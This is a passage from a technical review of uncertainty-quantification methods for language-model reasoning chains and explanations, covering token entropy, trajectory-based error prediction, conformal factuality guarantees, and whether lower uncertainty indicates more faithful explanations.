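| 3. Steven has 17 + 11 = 28 | "+" 0.6, "−" 0.4 | 0.97 bits | 0.97/7 = 0.14 |

Average entropy falls by 0.33 bits from step 1 to step 2 and by 0.03 bits from step 2 to step 3, so the chain seems to become more certain. Step 3 is the only step that the model had a real chance of getting wrong, but it looks the safest because its average entropy is the lowest.

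If the model had drawn the minus sign and continued with "11 = 6" with no further uncertainty, step 3 would have had the same entropy, because entropy depends on the probabilities of all the possible tokens and not on which one the model draws. The probability of the drawn token would have been 0.4 instead of the plus sign's 0.6. But the first word, "Jake", was harmless and had a probability of only 0.25, so a reader looking for improbable tokens would check it first.

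### Doubt about wording and doubt about content

An average over all tokens gives the choice between "He" and "Jake" slightly more weight than the choice between adding and subtracting. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty about which claim to make next, how to word it, and what it should assert. Only uncertainty about what to assert suggests a factual mistake. Its measure, claim-conditioned probability, is the probability of the stated meaning among alternatives that make the same type of claim. In the example, this would be about 1 throughout steps 1 and 2, and 0.6 at the plus sign.

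*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which a Llama model tracks football players who swap positions. The model wrote that Claire was now left midfielder, when she was right midfielder, and the word "left" had a probability of 0.773. It later began its conclusion with "At the end of the match". The word "At" had a probability of only 0.252, but "After" and "Now" would have led to the same conclusion. The mistaken token was therefore three times as probable as the harmless one.

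The long chains of thought that reasoning models write contain many such harmless choices. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) picks out the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each chain and looks for clusters of them. The clusters consist mainly of words that mark a transition or a change of direction, and rarely of subject-specific terms.

One remedy is to average only over tokens that carry content. For questions about tables, *Rethinking Stepwise Model Routing* (2026) averages over the tokens that come from the table separately from the rest. If we do the same with the numbers and symbols in the peaches chain, steps 1 and 2 score 0 and step 3 scores 0.97/5 = 0.19 bits, so the risky step now stands out. It is much harder to say in advance which words carry the content of an explanation for refusing a loan.

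### Following uncertainty along the chain

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, treat the uncertainty of a chain as a curve and use its shape to predict whether the final answer is right. At each token they compute three measures:

- the entropy
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token
- an estimate of how much that probability would vary if the model's parameters were slightly different

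They compute all three for the next token and again for the final answer, which gives six curves per chain. They summarise each curve with five numbers: its averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a fitted straight line, and how well that line fits. They then train a simple classifier on these 30 numbers to predict which chains end in a right answer. The table shows the AUROC on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and small logic puzzles (ProntoQA).

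| Model | Parameters | Maths | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 billion | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The curves are useful on the maths problems, but for two of the five models they barely beat chance on the logic puzzles. On the maths problems, next-token entropy alone reached 0.68 to 0.79, so the more elaborate measures add only a little.

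Chains that ended in a wrong answer generally had higher uncertainty throughout, and their uncertainty fell less from start to finish. (One passage in the paper's discussion has it falling more, but the abstract and the detailed analysis both have it falling less.) Since the gap is already present in the first quarter of the chain, the curve may partly measure how difficult the question is for the model. In that case, it would predict wrong answers well without being sensitive to any particular mistake.

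One of the paper's examples shows that individual peaks are hard to interpret. Qwen 3 was asked how much more likely one outcome of rolling a die was than another. It misinterpreted this as a ratio rather than a difference, and answered 200% instead of 25%. Uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the level of the surrounding text at the sentence where the model chose the ratio. But the curve also had many earlier peaks where the text had no visible error, and the largest peaks were at the start of the chain and at the heading "Final Answer".

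*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) also finds that shape matters. It measures the model's uncertainty about the final answer at each step. Keeping only the chains with steadily falling uncertainty raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and retained 73.7% of the questions. Selecting chains by their entropy at the last step raised accuracy by only 2.2 points.

The same paper reports that token probabilities become a worse guide to the final answer later in the chain. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.186 at the start to 0.312 at step 7. A likely reason, suggested by Wen and colleagues, is that a model can continue confidently from its own earlier mistake. For example, after mistakenly writing "17 − 11", it can still give "6" a high probability.

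### Asking for the answer again

*TrAC* combines a curve of this kind with its check of whether the model repeats its answer when given its finished chain. For this check, a program removes the answer from the chain, adds "The final answer is" and lets the model write at most 16 more tokens.

The paper illustrates this with the equation 3(x − 2) = 24. Suppose the chain correctly reaches x − 2 = 8 and then x = 10, but the model copies the wrong number and answers 8. Token probabilities may not reveal the mistake, because 8 has just appeared in the chain and is a likely token. When the model answers again from the same chain, it writes 10, and the mismatch reveals the mistake.

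In tests with six models and five sets of maths problems, the two answers matched for 87.6% of right answers and 24.7% of wrong ones. If 80 out of 100 answers are right, a user who accepts only matching answers would keep about 70 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so accuracy among the accepted answers would be 93% instead of 80%. The user would also reject about 10 right answers.

TrAC also uses the probabilities of the tokens in the second answer. The table shows what each part contributes and the time taken relative to writing one chain.

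| Score | Average AUROC | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the chain's tokens | 0.672 | 1.00 |
| Shape of the uncertainty curve | 0.789 | 1.00 |
| Asking again | 0.834 | 1.02 |
| TrAC (curve and asking again) | 0.894 | 1.02 |
| Agreement among eight full chains | 0.878 | 2.39 |

Training on known answers does not seem to explain TrAC's advantage over a simple count of agreeing chains, since a trained version of the eight-chain method scored 0.871, no better than the simple count. TrAC can also help when all eight chains give the same answer and counting them can't separate right answers from wrong ones. This happened in 7,485 cases, and 243 of those answers were wrong. Asking again still separated right from wrong in this group, with an AUROC of 0.839.

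Outside maths the results are weaker. On graduate-level science questions and puzzles about dates, asking again averaged 0.685, compared with 0.791 for eight chains.

The second answer depends on the chain, since AUROC fell from 0.834 to 0.681 when the researchers asked again with a mismatched chain. A match therefore suggests that the answer follows from the chain, at least as the model interprets it, but the chain may still be wrong. If the model subtracts 11 from 17 when it should have done something else, and answers 6, it will almost certainly answer 6 again when given the same chain.

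### Adding checks on the steps

*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by checking the steps too. Its main tests use Llama 3.1 8B and questions that require facts from several documents. A small trained network uses the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes for each token, to estimate whether the conclusion is right. A separate language model with 24 billion parameters then checks whether each step is supported by the documents, fits the earlier steps and helps establish the conclusion. A final stage combines the results of these checks with the first estimate and with token probabilities into one confidence score.

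On HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, ChainUQ had an AUROC of 0.759. Average token entropy scored 0.513, little better than chance. An earlier method that also uses hidden states reached 0.749, so most of ChainUQ's gain over token entropy comes from access to the model's internals. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, average entropy scored 0.383, so the model tended to be more certain of its tokens when its answer was wrong.

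The evidence from the steps mainly makes the confidence score more accurate. On HotpotQA, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.011, compared with 0.020 for the best simpler correction. Using it also gave the smallest gap on one of the three other datasets, but simpler corrections did slightly better on the remaining two.

These figures depend on the judge model. On three of the four datasets, the same model also grades the answers, so its mistakes can affect both the score and the standard for testing the score. Yu and colleagues compared its judgments with those of two models about three times its size, which agreed with it on at least 91% of steps and 94% of answers. That is reassuring, although different language models can make the same mistakes.

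The judge should reject the claim that "fewer" always means addition, even in an explanation that reaches 28. But ChainUQ is trained to predict right answers, so a false step lowers its confidence only to the extent that such steps tended to accompany wrong answers in training. The judge's verdicts are therefore more informative about the explanation than the final score is.

### Finding the faulty step

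The uncertainty curves, TrAC and ChainUQ are all trained and tested to predict whether the *answer* is right. To find out whether token probabilities help predict if a step is right, researchers need chains whose steps are labeled right or wrong.

Wei and colleagues used solutions to 2,516 maths problems in which people had marked the first wrong step. They discarded everything after that step, ran five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters over the remaining text, and tested whether the fall in entropy at a step, ΔH, could separate right steps from wrong ones. ΔH did about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53.

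Entropy ended lower on average in correct solutions than in wrong ones for all five models, although it declined only weakly for the two Qwen 3 models on two of the four sets of problems. Differences in wording that hide this pattern at a single step partly cancel out over a whole solution. The models were reading solutions that other models had written, so the result may not hold exactly for solutions they write themselves.

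Wei and colleagues then trained models with a reward for correct answers reached with low, quickly falling entropy. This made the models more accurate and their chains shorter, but it could also make entropy less informative if the models learn to write confidently even when they are wrong.

The level of entropy at a step identifies wrong steps slightly better than the change in entropy does. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) compared the level of entropy with a method that examines the model's internal computation. They replace parts of Llama 3.1 8B with substitutes that are easier to interpret, trace which components influenced each step, and train a classifier on the resulting network of influences. The table shows how well each method identified wrong steps. The last two columns show how many right steps each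 method would flag in order to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, tracing | Right steps flagged, entropy | Right steps flagged, tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.54 | 0.76 | 98% | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.92 | 85% | 37% |
| Maths word problems | 0.57 | 0.70 | 87% | 80% |

Tracing works well on pure arithmetic, but on word problems like the one about peaches it would still flag four out of five correct steps. The patterns that indicate a mistake also differ from task to task, and Zhao and colleagues consider the method too slow for practical use. Grünefeld and colleagues claim to improve on it, but their AUROC of 0.783 is for predicting the final answer, while the 0.702 from Zhao and colleagues for the same model and dataset is for judging single steps, which is probably harder.

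Wen and colleagues add slight noise to the model's representation of the preceding text and measure how much the probability of each token changes. In the football example, the probability of the harmless "At" barely changed, from 0.252 to 0.248, while that of the mistaken "left" fell from 0.773 to 0.696. They tested the method on three models' responses to maths and logic problems, each with at least one wrong step, and flagged the tenth of each response that each method rated most uncertain. Average entropy located the first wrong step in 10% to 19% of cases, claim-conditioned probability in 20% to 31%, and the best version of their own method in 34% to 45%. This is clear progress, but a reader who checked only the flagged parts would still miss the first mistake more than half the time.

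### When the provider hides the probabilities or the reasoning

The methods need very different kinds of access to the model.

| Method | What its score predicts | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy curve | Right answer | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens |
| All six curves of Grünefeld and colleagues | Right answer | Probabilities and the model's parameters |
| TrAC | Right answer | Probabilities, and the ability to continue from a finished chain |
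| ChainUQ | Right answer | Hidden states, and a second model as judge |
| Noise test of Wen and colleagues | Location of uncertain steps | The model's internal representation of the text |
| Tracing by Zhao and colleagues | Right step | The ability to replace parts of the model |

Anyone who runs an open model has all of this, but users of closed models have at most the token probabilities. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek provided these through one of their interfaces, while *SELFDOUBT*, a few months later, describes them as unavailable through companies' general-use interfaces.

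Providers that release probabilities usually list only the most likely tokens. Wei and colleagues calculate entropy from the top 20 and TrAC from the top 5, rescaled to add up to 1. This is accurate when the model is fairly certain but can be far off when it isn't. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.15 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.85 equally. The true entropy is about 9.1 bits, but a calculation from the top five gives 0.2 bits, which wrongly suggests that the model is nearly certain.

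If the provider hides the probabilities but shows the full chain, some of the signal remains. A user may be able to have the model answer again from its chain and check whether the answers match. In TrAC's tests, this match alone had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.834 when the probabilities of the second answer were also available. SELFDOUBT needs only the text and weighs hedging words against words that signal checking. It averaged 0.776 on the same maths problems, close to the 0.789 of the probability curve.

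A summary of the reasoning is a greater obstacle. It may leave out the hedges that SELFDOUBT counts. It may also leave out a step that the answer depends on, in which case a second answer could differ even if the original reasoning was sound. Token probabilities for the summary would not help much, because they would reflect the word choices of the model that wrote it.

A user could also run an open model over the visible text and measure the open model's entropy, much as Wei and colleagues did with solutions written by other models. High entropy would mean that the open model was uncertain in predicting the text, which may have little to do with how certain the original model was.

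## Statistical guarantees for explanations

Readers can't tell from an agreement score of 0.8 how often explanations with that score are wrong. Conformal risk control is a statistical procedure that puts an upper limit on the average error, even if the underlying scores are poor. It needs examples that people have already labelled, and new cases must resemble those examples.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled examples

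*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the procedure with images of the gut. A model estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to a polyp, and a program highlights every pixel whose estimate is above a threshold. The loss for an image is the share of the polyp that the program misses. Lowering the threshold never increases the loss, because it only adds highlighted pixels.

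The user chooses a target α for the average loss, say 0.1. The procedure finds the highest threshold at which the average loss on the labelled images is slightly below the target, and applies that threshold to new images. With 1,000 labelled images, the loss on 781 others averaged 0.0987 over repeated random splits.

For a loss between 0 and 1 and n labelled examples, "slightly below" means

average loss on the labelled examples ≤ α − (1 − α)/n

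With a target of 0.45 and 100 examples, the limit is 0.45 − 0.55/100 = 0.4445. The small margin allows for the new case having the maximum loss of 1. If that happens and the 100 examples have a total loss of 44.45, the average over all 101 is 45.45/101 = 0.45.

The procedure also assumes that the examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new case is then no more likely than any other to be the worst of the 101, so its expected loss is at most the target.

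A stricter target needs more examples. For α = 0.05 and fewer than 19 examples, the limit is below zero, so no threshold can meet it. The procedure then gives the most cautious output, which in the polyp example means highlighting the whole image.

### Sets of words for medical questions

Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, apply this procedure to token importance explanations. A prompt has the model score each word of a question from 0 to 1, and the words at or above a threshold form the explanation set. Human annotators have marked the words they consider essential, and the loss is the share of these that the set leaves out:

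loss = 1 − (marked words in the set) / (all marked words)

Suppose annotators mark "11", "fewer" and "17" in the peaches problem, and the model scores "17" at 0.9, "fewer" at 0.8, "Steven" at 0.6 and "11" at 0.5. The table shows the resulting sets, along with invented averages for 100 labelled questions.

| Threshold | Explanation set | Loss for this question | Average loss, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
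| 0.9 | 17 | 0.67 | 0.610 |
| 0.8 | 17, fewer | 0.33 | 0.447 |
| 0.6 | 17, fewer, Steven | 0.33 | 0.380 |
| 0.5 | 17, fewer, Steven, 11 | 0 | 0.290 |

For a target of 0.45, the average loss must not exceed 0.4445. A threshold of 0.8 gives a loss slightly above this limit, so if the model uses only these four scores, the procedure chooses 0.6. The average loss is then well below the target, and the sets are larger than they need to be. This can easily happen with language models, which tend to give round numbers.

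The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix compares the average loss with 0.45 itself and would choose 0.8. This weaker rule guarantees only 0.4554 with 100 examples, which hardly matters, but only 0.50 with ten.

Li and Huai tested versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash that had been further trained on the datasets, with target average losses of 0.45 and 0.8. The average loss stayed at or below the target. For example, with a target of 0.45, Gemini's average loss was 0.44 on MedExpQA, a set of clinical cases. At the same target, its explanation sets averaged 2.99 words on MedMCQA, a much larger set of multiple-choice medical questions. In one example, annotators had marked four of the six words in the set: "lateral", "knee", "tackled" and "twisting".

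These targets are lenient. At a target of 0.45, the sets include, on average, at least 55% of the words that people marked, and at a target of 0.8, at least 20%. A set that may lack nearly half of the essential words seems a weak basis for a medical decision, although Li and Huai conclude that fewer than three words can give users a correct explanation.

### When the wording of the question is noisy

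The guarantee may fail when users phrase questions differently from the labelled examples. Li and Huai therefore propose a variant for questions in which noise has replaced up to a fixed number of words with synonyms. The variant gives each word its highest score across all versions of the question that such replacements could produce. If "fewer" scores 0.5 in the question as typed but 0.8 when "fruits" replaces "peaches", it gets 0.8 and enters the set at a threshold of 0.6.

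The guarantee still holds because the clean question is among the versions. A word's highest score across the versions can't be lower than its score in the clean question, so the variant's set includes every word that the ordinary method would choose for the clean question. In tests on noisy MedMCQA questions, the ordinary method often exceeded the target loss, while the variant stayed within it but selected slightly larger sets.

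Li and Huai justify the variant by citing typing errors and ambiguous phrasing, but its guarantee covers only replacements from a list of synonyms. The number of versions to score also grows quickly. A question with 20 words, five synonyms for each word and at most two replacements has 4,851 versions.

### What the limit on the loss covers

The guarantee applies to the average loss across questions. If the loss is 0 for half of all questions and 0.9 for the other half, the average is 0.45 and meets the target, but a user can't tell which half a question belongs to. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples. A developer who draws an unrepresentative set could choose a threshold that is too high and exceed the target on every later batch of questions.

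Meeting the target is no evidence that the model's scores are good. A set containing every word of the question always has a loss of 0, so a program that ignored the model and showed the whole question 55% of the time and nothing the rest of the time would have an average loss of exactly 0.45.

The size of the sets is better evidence. With random scores, a set would need about 11 words of a 20-word question to include 55% of the marked words. The sets average 2.99 words, which suggests that the model's scores are informative. A direct comparison with random scores, or with a simple rule such as picking out the medical terms, would have shown how informative they are.

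The loss also does not depend on the model's answer. A model that lists "11", "fewer" and "17" for the peaches problem has a loss of 0 whether it answers 6 or 28. The annotators marked words based on a written explanation of the question, not on how any model reached its answer, so the guarantee concerns plausibility and not faithfulness. The same three words would count as a perfect explanation even if the model had memorised the answer or followed a hint from the user.

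A set of words is also a very limited explanation. The set "11", "fewer", "17" fits both 17 + 11 and 17 − 11, so it doesn't tell a pupil whether to add or subtract. A guarantee for an explanation written in sentences has to cover claims that can be true or false.

### Removing doubtful claims from a text

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, offer a statistical guarantee for ordinary text. GPT-4 splits its response into separate claims, and each claim gets a score, for example by counting how many of five new responses also contain it. The method deletes claims that score below a threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a shorter text. The method guarantees that everything in the shortened text is correct with probability at least 1 − α.

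The method sets the threshold using sample responses in which people have labelled each claim true or false. For each response, it finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims. With 50 labelled responses and α = 0.2, it sorts the 50 thresholds and uses the 41st lowest. The threshold that a new response needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among them, so it is no higher than the 41st with probability 41/51, or 80.4%.

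The researchers labelled 50 GPT-4 responses for each of three datasets. For short biographies, fewer than a third of the original responses were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. For maths problems, filtering raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed only a tenth of the claims.

Results from small labelled sets vary a good deal. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data, using half to set the threshold and half to test it, the share of correct responses had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A developer with one small set who aims for 80% correct responses could easily end up with 70%.

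*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) extends the method with scores learned from data. It also lets the guaranteed level of correctness vary between prompts, so that a response to a difficult prompt can keep more of its content if its guarantee is weaker.

### Keeping the argument together

Deleting claims one at a time works for a biography, where a date of birth doesn't depend on a career, but it can ruin an argument. Suppose an explanation of the peaches problem has the steps "Jake has 17", "Steven has 11 more than Jake" and "So Steven has 28", and the middle step is deleted because it gets a low score. The remaining steps are true, but they no longer explain why Steven has 28.

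*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) requires each step of an explanation to follow from the question, accepted knowledge and the earlier steps that remain after filtering. GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps depend on which, and the method keeps a step only if it also keeps everything the step depends on. On competition maths problems, 90% of the filtered explanations met this standard, and filtering kept close to 80% of the steps.

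Coherence also made the filtered explanations more useful. When GPT-4 had to fill in the gaps in explanations filtered for coherence at α = 0.05, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%. With explanations whose claims had been filtered separately, it fell only to 26%. At α = 0.1, however, only 64% of the error-free filtered explanations still contained a correct final answer.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access to the true logical dependencies between steps, which may not be available. The minimum level of correctness holds even with an inaccurate graph of these dependencies, provided that people judge the filtered explanations as a whole. Graph quality matters when annotators save effort by labelling single steps and a program infers from the graph which combinations are sound. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues used such labels on another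 dataset, the results somewhat missed the target.

Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, keep an unbroken run of steps from the start of the chain of thought, so they don't need the graph. A separate scoring model estimates the risk of a mistake in each step, and the method stops before the first step whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. The loss is 1 if the kept steps contain a labelled mistake and 0 otherwise, so conformal risk control applies directly. With 100 labelled chains and a target of 5%, at most four chains may have a mistake in the kept steps.

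One of their examples resembles the peaches problem. James has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14, and the model must find what percentage of his cards are then water cards. The model correctly found that 32 water cards remained, but left out the lost cards when it calculated the new total as 90 + 14 = 104. That step had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the method stopped there. A later step, dividing 32 by 104, had a score of 0.043, so a filter that judged each step separately would have kept it even though it uses the wrong total.

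At a target of 5%, the method kept 97% of the steps on arithmetic problems and 82% on grade-school maths problems. The researchers had four models finish the problems from the kept steps. In five of eight comparisons, the models did better with these steps than with the question alone, the full chain, or a version of the method that keeps either the whole chain or nothing. The difference from the best alternative ranged from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 5.5.

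### How much of the explanation survives

Enforcing a strong guarantee can remove a lot of correct reasoning. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that at strict targets the graph method deletes up to 60% of the true claims. In one case, it deleted all 12 steps of a solution even though every step was correct. The solution used a valid but uncommon technique that the model rarely used when it solved the problem again, so scores based on repetition made the steps look doubtful.

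Hittesdorf and colleagues instead train the scoring function to keep as many true claims as possible, using features such as a step's position in the graph. Their method kept nine of the 12 steps. It came within half a percentage point of a 97% correctness target and kept an average of 1.76 claims per problem. That is more than twice the 0.73 kept with the older scores, but the original solutions averaged 7.3 claims.

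*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the threshold while the model is still reasoning, so that the model stops before the risk becomes too high. The paper compares a guarantee that no wrong step remains with a guarantee that no right step is missing. Each is meant to hold for 90% of explanations.

| Questions | Steps kept, if no wrong step may remain | Steps removed, if no right step may be missing |
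|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 35% | 7% |
| Grade-school maths | 27% | 4% |
| General knowledge | 25% | 10% |

Excluding every wrong step means removing about two-thirds to three-quarters of the explanation. Keeping every right step means removing little, but leaves about half a wrong step per explanation on average. This second guarantee is similar to Li and Huai's, which also limits what an explanation leaves out but not what it wrongly includes.

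Cheung and colleagues kept a far larger share of the steps on grade-school maths, even with a stricter target. But their scoring model had been trained to check mathematical steps, and the two studies used different chains of thought, so the figures don't show that stopping at the first risky step is the better method.

Another way to reduce the loss from filtering is to replace the deleted claims with new text. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples responses that already meet the required score. It reports that this produces more useful biographies and maths solutions than filtering does at the same target, especially where claims depend heavily on one another.

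An empty explanation contains no mistakes, so it counts as correct. Suppose a filter returns nothing for 50 of 100 questions, and 10 of the other 50 explanations contain a mistake. The filter meets a 90% target, but only 80% of the non-empty explanations are correct. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that filtered responses were often empty or uninformative at high targets. They recommend reporting how often the output is not empty and how often the non-empty outputs are correct.

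### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

Chen and colleagues also tested labelled examples that don't resemble the new cases. When they set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to responses from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, correctness could fall below the target, most noticeably on maths problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including similar false claims among the labelled examples restored the guarantee but left many more responses empty.

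A company would therefore need new labelled explanations whenever it changes its model or its users start asking different kinds of questions. Labelling is expensive, and researchers increasingly use language models to do it. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each claim is supported, and acknowledges that the judge's mistakes weaken the practical meaning of the target. If the judge and the explaining model both wrongly take "fewer" to mean subtraction, the guarantee can hold even though the explanations are wrong.

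The filtering methods extend statistical guarantees from sets of words to sentences and chains of thought, but they guarantee only correctness according to the labels. Cheung and colleagues state that their method does not certify faithfulness. Filtering can even make an explanation less faithful. Suppose a model adds whenever a problem contains "fewer", and explains that the word always means addition. A good filter will delete that claim because it is false, even though it is the only sentence that reveals how the model reached 28.

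## Whether lower uncertainty means a more faithful explanation

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether a model's more certain explanations are more faithful, meaning that they describe how the model really reached its answer. A reader may conclude that an explanation is faithful because the model states 95% confidence in it or gives it ten times in a row. Researchers have tested this inference by measuring uncertainty and faithfulness on the same material and checking whether they correlate. In some studies the more certain explanations were more faithful, in others they were less faithful, and some comparisons showed no relationship.

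### Comparing five datasets

Tanneru and colleagues conclude that less uncertain explanations are more faithful, and suggest that uncertainty could serve as a test of faithfulness. For chains of thought, they measured uncertainty by how well repeated explanations agreed with each other. They measured faithfulness by early answering, which cuts the chain short and checks whether the answer changes. They considered the chains more faithful if the answer changed more often. They tested InstructGPT on 100 questions from each of five datasets, averaged both scores for each dataset, and compared the averages. They report that agreement and faithfulness rose together for four of the five datasets.

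With only five points, at least four would fall in rising order in 17 of the 120 possible arrangements, or 14% of the time, even if agreement and faithfulness were unrelated.

The datasets also differ in ways that could create the trend. Three contain maths problems with numerical answers, and two contain questions with only two possible answers. If a model can't work out the answer from a shortened chain and has to guess, its guess will match its original answer about half the time when there are two options, but almost never when the answer is a number. Early answering will therefore tend to rate the chains for maths problems as more faithful. Explanations of maths problems may also agree more, because they repeat the same sums. Agreement and faithfulness could then rise together across datasets even if agreement didn't predict which explanations within a dataset were faithful.

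Tanneru and colleagues tested the faithfulness of token importance explanations differently. They replaced the question's words that were on the model's list with synonyms, and checked whether the synonyms appeared in the same positions on the new list. If the original list for the peaches problem is "fewer, 11, 17" and "less" replaces "fewer" in the question, the new list should be "less, 11, 17". Here too, higher agreement went with higher faithfulness across the five datasets.

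That result is almost guaranteed, because the researchers test faithfulness the same way they measure uncertainty with paraphrases. In both cases, they reword the question and calculate how many words keep their rank on the list. A model that always listed the first three words of the question would get a perfect score on the faithfulness test, and on agreement too if the paraphrases left those words unchanged. But its lists would have nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

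### Comparing questions within a dataset

Da and colleagues avoid the differences between datasets by comparing questions within each one. They collected ten explanations per question from five models, then repeatedly drew random samples of 20 questions to estimate the correlation between uncertainty and faithfulness. They drew 1,000 samples from each dataset, but these reuse the same questions, so the estimates are less precise than they would be with 1,000 independent samples.

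They also use early answering, and a changed answer again counts as a sign of faithfulness. Their score for a chain is 1 minus the share of cut-off points at which the model gives its original answer. The complete chain counts as one of these points, and its answer is the original one by definition, so a chain with n steps can't score above 1 − 1/n. The maximum is 0.67 for three steps and 0.90 for ten, so longer chains can look more faithful just because they are longer. The first cut-off point comes after the first step, so the score doesn't test whether the model could have answered without any steps.

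If explanations with lower uncertainty are more faithful, uncertainty and faithfulness should be negatively correlated. The table shows the correlations for the graph method, which compares the structure of repeated explanations, and for three of the four methods Da and colleagues compared it with. GSM8K consists of maths problems and BoolQ of yes-or-no questions.

| Dataset and model | Graphs | Matching steps | Embeddings | Entailment |
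|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-4o mini | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| BoolQ, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | −0.29 | −0.22 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| BoolQ, Llama 3.3 70B | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| BoolQ, Llama 3 8B | −0.24 | −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| BoolQ, Phi-4 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | −0.35 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | −0.22 | −0.40 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
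| GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B | −0.43 | −0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 0.12 | −0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The correlations for the graph method range from −0.43 to 0.12, with a median of −0.18. Even the strongest correlation would account for only 18% of the variation in faithfulness between questions, and the median for about 3%. The method has the most negative correlation in only six of the ten rows, although Da and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms the others. They attribute the weaker results for Phi-4 and Llama 3 8B to these models' difficulty building graphs. But on BoolQ, Llama 3 8B has a much stronger correlation than GPT-4o mini, which built graphs more reliably.

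The column for matching steps is hard to interpret. It uses the agreement measure of Tanneru and colleagues, which is high when uncertainty is low, so its correlation with faithfulness should be positive if more certain explanations are more faithful. But Da and colleagues look for a negative correlation here too. If they first converted agreement into uncertainty, the negative values for all five models on GSM8K support the earlier finding that consistent explanations are more faithful. If they didn't, the same values contradict that finding, and the graph method would perform best in seven rows instead of six.

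The embedding method gives positive correlations in nine of the ten rows, and the strongest correlation in the table, 0.68, is also positive. In these cases the model relied more on its steps for the questions where its explanations varied more. Differences in question difficulty could easily cause this. On a hard question, a model is more likely to try different approaches in different runs and to need its written steps to reach the answer.

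Difficulty could explain why the graph method's correlation is negative. Its variance score is lower when all ten graphs differ than when they form two groups. Suppose the graphs form two groups on moderately hard problems and all differ on the hardest. The model needs its steps most on the hardest problems, so low variance would go with high faithfulness, even though the model was least consistent there. The other two distance methods also use variance, but their correlations are mostly positive, so this effect would have to be stronger for graphs than for plain text. Recalculating the correlations using average distance instead of variance would show whether it is.

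### Stated confidence and predictable behaviour

Mayne and colleagues measured simulatability gain, which is how much better observers predict a model's answers to related questions after reading its explanation. They also had each of their 18 models rate its confidence as high, medium or low, and an appendix to their paper compares these ratings with the gain. The table pools all the models and observers, and its last column shows how often the models' own answers were right.

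| Stated confidence | Predictions | Observers right without explanation | Observers right with explanation | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) | Model's answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 161,265 | 67.4% | 79.4% | 11.9 (11.7 to 12.1) | 57.3% |
| Medium | 229,999 | 68.6% | 78.8% | 10.2 (10.0 to 10.3) | 58.1% |
| Low | 7,862 | 59.4% | 63.9% | 4.5 (3.4 to 5.5) | 67.8% |

Explanations with higher stated confidence helped observers more, even though the models were most often right when they stated low confidence. The gain was 37% of the largest possible improvement for high confidence, 32% for medium and 11% for low. Mayne and colleagues call this pattern interesting. It matters because stated confidence might still be useful for judging an explanation when it fails as a guide to whether the answer is right.

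Filtering explanations by confidence would not be very useful yet. Only 2% of the predictions involve low confidence, so discarding those explanations changes little. Keeping only the high-confidence ones would mean discarding about 60% of the explanations, and would raise the average gain from 10.8 points to 11.9.

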